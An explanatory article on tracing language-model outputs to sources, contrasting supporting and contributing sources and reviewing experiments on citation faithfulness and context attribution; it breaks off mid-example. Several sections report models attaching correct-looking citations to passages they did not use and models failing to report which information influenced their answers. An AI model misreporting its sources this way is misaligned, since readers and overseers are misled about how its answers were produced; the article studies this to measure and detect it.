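# Provenance and explanation: what tracing a language model's sources shows about its behaviour

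## The difference between a source, a cause and a mechanism

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Source tracing, which researchers usually call attribution, links something the model has written to what lies behind it. That might be a web page the model cites, a document its developers trained it on, or part of the calculation inside the network. A reader may want such a link to check a fact, and an author may want it as grounds for payment. Many people also hope it will tell them why the model wrote what it did, which is difficult because "where did this come from?" has more than one meaning.

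*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a very simple example. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model has two passages in its context, one containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and the other praising Berlin's night-life. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first passage, the answer is correct and the cited passage supports it.

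Two quite different histories could lie behind that output. The model may have taken "Berlin" from the passage. Or it may have produced "Berlin" from what it absorbed in training and then attached a citation to a passage that happened to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The printed text is identical either way. So it helps to pull apart three questions:

- Where can a reader find this statement?
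- What would the model have answered without that text?
- What computation produced the answer?

Reading the passage is enough to establish where the statement can be found. Finding out what the model would have answered without the passage requires deleting it and asking again. Describing the computation requires examining the network's internals and intervening on its parts.

### From training text to answer

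A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion of them. Training sets these numbers. The training software feeds the model a piece of text and computes the loss, a score of how badly the model predicted each next word. It then computes a gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The software shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next piece of text. FineWeb, a public collection of training text, contains 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. When training ends, the weights contain no index linking them to the documents that shaped them, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*.

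A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, which for almost any model includes the capital of Germany. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which data can reach an answer, training and the context. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the question, any instructions and any passages. It influences that one answer without changing the weights.

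Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds retrieved text to a language model's context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the name, paired a model's parametric memory with a searchable store of text that people could inspect and replace. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tests a simple version, in which a search program fetches relevant text from Wikipedia and the software joins it to the question. One of the search programs in that study, BM25, needs no access to the language model. It is a standard keyword formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length.

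The causal order, then, is as follows. Training documents shape the weights, the weights process the context, and that processing yields both the answer and the citation marker. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the chain as a probability:

$$P(y \mid M(x, E \mid T, \theta))$$

This is the chance that model $M$ writes output $y$, given the user's prompt $x$ and external material $E$, where training on data $T$ produced the weights $\theta$.

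The order determines how an experimenter can test a document's effect. $T$ affects $y$ only through $\theta$, so deleting a document from the developer's disks after training doesn't change the answer. To see that document's effect, someone must train the model again without it. A passage in $E$ acts directly, so an experimenter can delete it and ask again, which takes little compute.

The answer and the citation marker both come at the end of the chain, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that the marker reflects how the answer was produced. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another to see what changes. The model's decision to cite seemed to depend heavily on the shallow cue of whether the thing named in the question also appeared in the document. Van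 Dort and Heuss conclude that a process running in parallel to the answer can produce the citation. The evidence comes from one model and short factual questions, but it is enough to show that a citation need not be a by-product of reading the document.

Tracing can target any point along the chain. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that score parts of the input, training documents, or internal components. All three kinds of method use the same techniques: removing or altering something and observing the output, fitting a simple additive model to the results of many such changes, or computing a gradient. For the Berlin answer, one could score the words of the passage, an encyclopaedia article in the training data, or a group of artificial neurons.

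High scores at different points are compatible. Even if the model copied "Berlin" from the passage, it could do so only because training had given it weights that copy from passages. The question of whether an output came from the training data or the document often has no single answer, because both contributed to it.

### Supporting and contributing sources

Much of the confusion is about words. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities had been using "attribution" to mean different things. In work on citations, attributing a statement means finding a text that supports it. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and we can more plainly call the text a supporting source. In work on training data, it means finding a text that influenced the model to produce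 the statement. This is contributive attribution, and the text is a contributing source.

The formal definitions distinguish support from contribution. Whether a source $s$ supports a statement $z$ depends only on the source and the statement, $v(z, s)$. Whether $s$ contributed also depends on the model, $v^{M}(z, s)$, because the definition compares model $M$ with a counterpart trained without $s$. The set of supporting sources is therefore "independent of the model itself". The passage would support the sentence about Berlin equally well if a different model or a person had written it, and a supporting source can be newer than the model.

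A checker can judge whether a source supports a statement by whether it contains the same words, contains a fair paraphrase, or logically implies the statement. The choice matters because a passage about Berlin's night life would pass a word-for-word check on the answer "Berlin", even though nobody could learn from it what the capital of Germany is.

Whether a document contributed to an answer depends on what counts as a change in that answer. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If retraining without a particular document makes the answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the answer has lost information, so the document contributed. If the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", only the units have changed, and on this reading the document did not contribute. Existing methods for training data mostly track the loss, which reflects how probable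 the original answer remains. A document can therefore get a high score even if removing it would not change the answer's meaning.

Their formal definition covers only training documents, but an appendix extends it to documents in the model's context, based on what the model would have written without them. "Contributing source" is most useful in this wider sense, meaning any document that causally affected the output. A citation is then faithful if the cited passage both supports the statement and contributed to it. In the Berlin case, the passage clearly supports the statement, but we don't know whether it contributed to it.

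### What would count as an explanation

Worledge and colleagues say plainly that methods for generating citations do not explain model behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the main well-developed ideas in the philosophy of science about what would explain it. Three tests drawn from these ideas are enough for language models.

An explanation should name something that made a difference. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills do not explain why, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, a cited passage does not explain a language model's answer if the model would have given the same answer without it.

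It should also predict what happens under a change. James Woodward, whose account of causation centres on experimental intervention, calls questions about such changes "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The claim that the passage supplied the answer, for example, implies that rewriting the passage to name Bonn should, at least often, change the answer to Bonn. If the model still answers "Berlin", the claim needs revising. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi likewise require accounts of neural networks to make predictions that a test could prove wrong. The predictions may hold over a limited range, as Hooke's law describes a spring only until it is overstretched.

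An explanation should also show how the cause had its effect. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery while the intermediate steps, its mechanism of action, remain unknown. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow the slogan "explaining why by explaining how" for this. They also distinguish an account that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own. For example, a program that looks up capitals in a table and a program that copies them off a page will both print "Berlin", but by different steps.

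A list of supporting sources passes none of these tests by itself. It shows a reader where to check the statement, which may be all a fact-checker needs, but it contains no claim about the model that an experiment could contradict.

A leave-one-out effect, the change in output when one item is removed, is more informative. It identifies an item that makes a difference and predicts the result of that one change. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) applies a careful version of this test to information supplied to a model. It records the model's answer with the information present, then samples four more answers with it removed. The information counts as influential if the original answer agrees with it and at most one of the other four does. It counts as non-influential if the original answer disagrees with it, or if at least three of the other four agree with it anyway.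 The remaining cases are not scored.

In that experiment, a competent model will presumably answer "Berlin" to the Berlin question all four times, so the passage will be classed as non-influential. But the model may still have copied the word from the passage on the original run. As Zhou and colleagues put it, "Influence measures dependence, not internal reliance". When either of two causes would have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing one may not change the answer, so a null result does not show that the model ignored the passage. A positive result also leaves the mechanism unclear, since the passage might have supplied the word or might only have tipped the balance between answers the model could already give. For training documents, the same experiment requires retraining the model, so researchers often use influence functions, formulas that estimate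 the effect from gradients.

Unless a model has been trained to report its sources accurately, its statements about them need to be checked by experiment. Zhou and colleagues tested whether eleven frontier models could report the influence of a user's suggested answer. They instructed each model to end its answer with a line naming whatever information it had relied on. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had been influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of the cases where it had made no difference. None of the eleven scored above 0.66 on a measure that averages accuracy across the two kinds of case, on which guessing scores 0.50. Fine-tuning on the results of removal tests brought four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90.

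A mechanism can pass all three tests if it holds up in experiments. If researchers trace "Berlin" from the passage through particular components to the output, and disabling those components stops the copying, they have a difference-maker, a prediction and the steps in between. But this explanation starts from the finished weights, so it doesn't show which documents gave the network that mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also limit such explanations to the model itself, which excludes the search program that selected the passage. How detailed the steps must be depends on the explanation's purpose, and philosophers disagree about whether more detail always makes an explanation better.

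### Traceability offered as understanding

Published texts that conflate tracing a model's sources with understanding the model are easy to find. IBM's *Untraceable attribution risk for AI*, an entry in the company's online atlas of AI risks last updated in June 2025, covers models whose training data nobody can inspect. IBM warns that without access to the data, the use of source attribution techniques can be "severely limited or impossible", and concludes that people who use, validate or audit such a model will struggle "to understand and trust" it.

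The warning about access is correct. If the documents are secret, an outsider cannot match an output against them, retrain without one of them, or check anyone else's claim about which ones mattered. But the inference from access to understanding is weak. An auditor with the complete training set behind the Berlin answer will probably find the fact stated many times, and will still not be able to say whether the model drew on its weights or on the passage, let alone by what steps.

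IBM does not always treat the two as the same thing. Its separate entry, *Unexplainable output risk for AI*, says outputs are hard to explain because architectures are complex, lists inaccessible data only as a further limit, and adds that wrong explanations might lead to over-trust. IBM's *Unreliable source attribution risk for AI* says that current techniques rely on approximations and might give incorrect results. But it also says that poor attribution makes the model hard to understand and trust, which suggests that good attribution would fix this. Good attribution would help somewhat, because knowing which document changed an answer narrows down what a mechanism has to account for.

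## Citations that are correct but were not used

Most people who trace an AI answer to a source do it by clicking a citation. Software commonly attaches citations in one of three ways, and the method partly determines what people can learn from them.

A system can answer first and search afterwards. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes a version in which the language model answers without any search, then software combines the question and answer into a query and retrieves passages that fit. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built one that cites the best match for each statement from among a hundred passages. Google has offered the public something similar with Gemini's "double-check" button. In 2024, Google explained on the button's help page that a green highlight meant Google Search had found content likely to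 be similar to the statement, but that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

A system can also retrieve passages, have the model answer with them in its context, and then search for sources that match the finished answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that this second search is independent of the first, so it can return a page that the model never received.

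The model can instead write the citations inline. The software numbers the passages, and the model is instructed to put a passage's number after each statement.

Citations that come from a search or a matching step after the answer can't report what the model relied on. The program that chooses them receives the text of the answer and a collection of documents, and nothing about how the model arrived at that text. Given "The capital of Germany is Berlin", it will return the same passage whether the model copied the sentence, remembered it or guessed. It may happen to pick a passage that the model did use, but the link is no evidence of that. (Some methods that work after the answer are different. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) also applies the term "post-hoc" to methods that trace sources from the model's hidden states or attention patterns, and these do at least look at the model.)

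Such citations can still be useful for checking. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing inline with adding citations after a draft, mostly on one 8-billion-parameter model. Human evaluators found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78 per cent of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69 per cent of those with inline citations. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. That is reasonable advice for a lawyer who wants to verify a summary, but it would be bad advice for someone who wants to know what the model relied on. The evaluation could not have revealed this problem, because its measures of citation quality covered only whether citations supported the claims or matched a reference list.

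The model that writes an inline citation has also processed the source passages, so the citation could accurately record which ones the model used. Whether it does has to be tested empirically.

### Four kinds of citation

A faithful citation is one whose passage both supports the statement and contributed to it. Wallat and colleagues, whose definition this is, also require that the passage really was in the context. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, whether or not the model used it. That gives four cases, which look like this with the two Berlin passages:

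| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the answer** | The model takes "Berlin" from the passage that names the capital, and cites it. This is a faithful citation. | The model produces "Berlin" from its weights and cites the passage that names the capital. The citation is correct but post-rationalised. |
| **The passage does not support the answer** | The night-life passage prompts the model to write "Berlin", and the model cites it. | The model produces "Berlin" from its weights and cites the night-life passage because the word appears there. |

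A reader who opens the link can catch a citation to the night-life passage but can't distinguish the two citations in the top row.

Experiments might show whether a citation is faithful by testing two consequences that Wallat and colleagues draw from the definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited passage, the model should change its statement or get the answer some other way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either. The experiments below build on these two ideas.

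### What citation scores measure

The usual way to grade citations doesn't require such an experiment. In 2023, Gao and colleagues introduced a widely used version with two scores, citation recall and citation precision. Both rely on an entailment model, a separate program that takes a passage $p$ and a statement $s$ and outputs $\phi(p, s) = 1$ if it classifies the statement as following from the passage, and $0$ otherwise.

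A statement $s_i$ with a set of cited passages $C_i$ gets a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and

$$\phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1,$$

meaning that the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Citation recall for an answer is the share of its statements that pass.

Precision is about surplus citations. A citation $c_{i,j}$ counts as irrelevant if the passage alone does not entail the statement and the other cited passages entail it without any help:

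$$\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1.$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that are not irrelevant and that belong to a fully supported statement.

In the precision test, Gao and colleagues remove a passage from the entailment model's input to see what changes. This resembles an ablation, but they never rerun the model that wrote the answer. Neither formula refers to that model, so the scores are the same whether "Berlin" came from the passage or from the model's training.

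Human judges are no better able than an entailment model to tell whether a system used the source it cites. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had human judges grade commercial systems and found that citations fully supported 58.7 per cent of Bing Chat's statements. That result is useful, but the judges were reading the same two texts that an entailment model reads, the statement and the cited source.

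Low citation recall can still show that many citations are useless to a reader, though high recall doesn't show that the model used them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any passages and attached citations afterwards. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, its answers were nearly as good as with passages (38.3 against 40.4 on their correctness measure), but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 26.7.

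### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether inline citations show which passages a model used. They studied Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to write answers grounded in retrieved documents. They took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer, and a search program picked five passages of about a hundred tokens each for every question. Although the citations appear inline, the model drafts its answer before adding them. Under Cohere's procedure, it predicts which passages are relevant and then which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and writes it again with them.

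The experiment then went as follows:

1. The model answers a question and cites passages for particular statements. These statements are short, two to four tokens on average, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The experimenters copy one cited statement and append it to a different document, where it has no factual context.
3. They run the model again with the doctored document in place.
4. They check whether the model now cites the doctored document for that statement.

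A model that cites the pages it relied on is unlikely to cite a page about something else just because someone added "Emperor penguin" to the end. Wallat and colleagues treat such a citation as a sign of post-rationalisation.

They planted the words in three kinds of document. When the document was random, the model cited it in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57 per cent for passages that the model had predicted to be relevant but had never cited, and 55 per cent for passages that it had already cited for some other statement.

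Changing the context can change the answer, so these percentages cover only the runs in which the experimenters could find the original statement in the new answer. That was 63 to 70 per cent of runs, including 936 of the 1,344 questions tested with random documents.

Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57 per cent of citations lacked faithfulness. That figure is how often Command R+ cited a document to which they had added text designed to attract a citation. It comes from the conditions they tried that were most likely to attract one, so it isn't an estimate of how many of the model's everyday citations are unfaithful. They also acknowledge assuming that the added text doesn't alter how the model arrives at its answer, and checking this would require looking inside the model.

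### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one of their cases, adding four words to a different document changed the citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the", taken from the model's answer, to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in the context and still contained the fact.

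Their control is to run the model on the same context without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

For their main measure, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited anywhere in its answer. The control rate for this measure is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, and a model that always picks its most probable next token will then write the original answer again, without citing that passage. For passages from unrelated questions, they had to measure the control rate, which was 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

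The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the doctored passage anywhere in the new answer gives raw rates of 79 to 90 per cent. But the control rate is 100 per cent, because the experimenters had picked those passages for being cited, and subtracting it makes the effect of planting negative on all four datasets. A stricter count, which looks only at the sentence that supplied the planted words, gives a positive effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the selected statement, so the artefact in the looser count doesn't by itself explain their 55 per cent.

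On the main measure, the citation followed the planted words in these shares of cases:

| Dataset | Type of text | Citations that followed the planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) |

Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is correct but was not used, a figure that fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets. They can't say whether the web pages scored lower because of the passages or because the answers were longer, and they advise against quoting a rate from a single dataset as a property of a model.

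Filtering may explain part of the gap between this 14 per cent and the 57 per cent for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan count every case, whether or not the planted words reappear in the new answer, because the words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nothing had been planted. If a similar share reappeared after planting, filtering out answers without the planted words would raise the 14 per cent to about 23 at most. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the model, the prompt and the choice of words to plant.

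Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a popular way to train search agents, helps. In this method, a program checks the final answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. They compared the Qwen model with three agents that other groups had trained from it in this way: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. None showed a detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from the original model on every dataset, and R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9 per cent against 2.9. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

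One would expect this result, because the reward depends on the answer and, for R-Search, on some of the search steps. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage loses no reward. But Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching. The result therefore doesn't cover agents that run their own searches, as they were trained to, and their choice of searches might affect what they cite.

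### Another reading of the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan raise an objection to their own measure. The doctored passage does contain the planted words, and their prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, so a model that cites the doctored passage might be following instructions. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

Citing a passage for the words it contains is more defensible when those words state a complete fact. "Heath Ledger plays the" is not a complete claim, and a careful reader would not cite a cartoon synopsis for it when the article on Ledger is available.

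On either reading, the marker follows the location of the words, so someone who takes it as a record of where the answer came from will sometimes be wrong. But a moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then chosen a marker by matching words, as van Dort and Heuss's evidence of a separate process for citing would suggest. A citation that doesn't move also doesn't prove that the model used the article, since a model that answers from memory and then looks for the best match will often pick the right one.

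### Changing the fact instead of the citation

One can test where the answer itself came from by changing the fact in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) do this with numbers, mostly dates. They find a value that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They count the claim as coming from the context if the model now gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original. They discard cases where the new answer contains neither value, and most where it contains both.

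In one case, the researchers changed the start date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, but the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages for it. In another, they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model reported that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The second answer is wrong, but its citation is faithful because the model took the year from the passages.

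Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open models, with 800 questions each:

| Model | Parameters | Claims that kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, though the evidence for this trend comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Llama did so at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the context, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell the two apart.

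The rates depend a good deal on how the passages are altered. An early version of the experiment changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. The same model answered from memory more often when the false dates were further from the truth, 4.6 per cent of the time for dates two to five years out and 16.3 per cent for dates 120 to 200 years out. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that part of what they measure is resistance to contradicting evidence, and that a model which rejects an impossible date is behaving well.

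In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false value and the true one, with a warning that the source looked wrong. This is more sensible than either expected outcome. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as answers from the context. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent.

A deeper difficulty is overdetermination. In ordinary use the passages and the model's memory usually agree, so either could have produced the answer, whereas swapping the value makes them conflict. A model that follows the false date might still have answered the original question from memory. If it rejects the false date, it might have relied on the passage in the original run and turned to memory only because the new date was implausible. The test shows clearly which source the model follows when the two conflict, but it gives only indirect evidence about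 the original run.

### Can software spot the unused citations?

After sorting the claims this way, Abbas and colleagues tested whether a standard entailment check could identify the ones from memory. Their score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context, so guessing would score 0.5. The main entailment model they tested scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six language models, and none of the three alternatives did detectably better than chance.

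They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, and the passage therefore supports the claim. That argument is right for ordinary citations and follows from the definitions, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it well. After the swap, the passages contradict every claim from memory, since they now contain 1866 where the answer has 1037, and a competent checker should notice that. The entailment model gave the claims from memory higher support on average than the claims from the context, so at least part of what they found is that these checkers are poor at comparing numbers.

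Abbas and colleagues also propose a detector that measures how uncertain the model is at the point in the answer where the disputed number appears, with and without the passages in its context. If the passages hardly change the uncertainty, the model probably had the number already. The detector scored between 0.70 and 0.88 on the six models, better than methods that remove one passage at a time. In real use, nobody would know which number to check. When the detector had to scan every number in the answer, its score on Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

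They don't think the detector is good enough to use. Claims from memory are rare, so most of the claims it flags are sound, and even at its best only 45 per cent of its flags were right. They also say it measures the wrong thing, because it picks up claims a model could have answered from memory, whether or not it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of those it still followed the false value.

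### What deep-research studies call faithfulness

Citations matter most in deep research, where agents search the web, read many pages and write long reports. Studies of these systems in 2026 have mostly measured whether the cited sources support the claims, though some give this measure a name that suggests it covers more.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on whether each link they cited worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the eleven proprietary models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.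 These failures are serious, but a reader can find them by opening the link. The study did not test whether the agents had used the pages that did support their claims.

Onweller and colleagues call their measure a fact check, which is a fair description. *CompareDR* (2026), a November benchmark for deep-research reports, is also clear about what it measures. Under its instructions for "citation verification", the grader decides whether the source text supports, partly supports or contradicts the claim.

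Other papers call the same measurement "faithfulness". *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) measures "claim-citation faithfulness" by combining a text-similarity score with ratings from a language model and two of the paper's authors on how well the citation supports the claim. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) defines "cited claim faithfulness" as the share of cited claims that the cited source entails, according to an entailment model. That share rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when the small model under test saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. Because the model's claims changed when Chaganti changed what it could read, the result is some evidence that the model was drawing on its sources overall, but it doesn't show which citations were faithful in the causal sense.

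*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) uses one score for whether citations match the expected sources and another for what happens when each passage is removed. Its main example is a question about two film directors. Both citations were correct, but the removal test labelled one of the cited passages as having little influence. That label is relative, though, because the cut-off is at least the median score for that question. The ten passages averaged 0.97 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so even the lowest-scoring passage must have scored about 0.7 or higher.

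Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closest to causal language in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. They study systems in which several agents pass notes to one another, and trace each error in the final report to the agent that introduced it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. One error type is "uncited input reliance", where an agent drew on notes that had no citation. To detect it, they have a language model find every passage in the agent's input that supports a sentence, delete the passages without citations, and check whether the rest still entail the sentence. They do not run the agent again without those notes. If an agent wrote a sentence from memory and only an uncited note happened to support it, this method would still count the agent as having relied on the note.

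## Measuring which passages an answer depended on

Context attribution scores passages by removing them from the context and computing how likely the model then is to write its original answer to the same question. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This method detects effects that checking whether the answer changes can miss. For example, if removing a passage lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will usually still write "Berlin".

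The simplest procedure removes one passage at a time, which gives each passage's leave-one-out effect. It needs a separate run for every passage and doesn't test the effect of removing two together.

### Random removals and a fitted line

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced context attribution as a task, along with a method that tests many combinations in few runs. It has three steps:

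1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it, and compute the probability of the original answer given what remains. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The formula is linear:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was kept and 0 if it was removed, and $f(v)$ is the resulting probability of the answer. The left side is the log-odds, which suits a linear model better than a probability does because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$.

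Thirty-two runs can be enough for a context of a hundred sentences because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. If $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences in the context accounted for nearly all of the effect.

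Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the scores in two ways. First, they remove the few highest-scoring sentences and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. A better method should find sentences whose removal makes it fall further. Second, they remove new random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain each time, and compute the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the totals and the probabilities put the removals in the same order.

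On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later repeated the rank-correlation check on Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models, using five datasets, and ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97. So ContextCite's attribution scores predict the effects of removal well. But both checks work by removing parts of the context, so they can't test whether removal is a good way to find out what a model used.

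Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Sources are also hard to measure when one statement in an answer follows from the previous one. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source. The experimenter removes parts of the context but leaves the first sentence of the answer in place, and the model can work out the age from the birth year.

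### Cheaper scores from attention weights

Attributing an answer with ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) reduce this by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. A transformer, the standard design for language models, contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much of that token's information it passes on.

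Averaging these weights across heads gives an unreliable record of what the model used. In the ContextCite experiments, the average worked nearly as well as removal for Llama-3-8B but quite badly for Phi-3-mini. Heads have different functions, so averaging mixes useful ones with irrelevant ones. For example, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put high weight on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the three distances the model listed in its answer. Two other heads put high weight on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

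Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

$A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $i$ while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's learned coefficient. The coefficients were fitted on 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals for each, so that the scores predicted the effects of those removals as well as possible. The fitting requires about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

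AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new formula to each answer with many removals. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task at hand. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't normally give. AT2 computes its scores from attention weights, but it is trained on the effects of removing passages, so a score is best understood as a prediction, made with little compute, of what removing the passage would do.

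### Two passages that state the same fact

Removal has trouble with repetition, and retrieved passages often repeat one another. Suppose someone asks when a village library opened, and the search program finds two passages, A and B, that both give the year 1931. The model doesn't know the answer, but either passage is enough:

| Passages in the context | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
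| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

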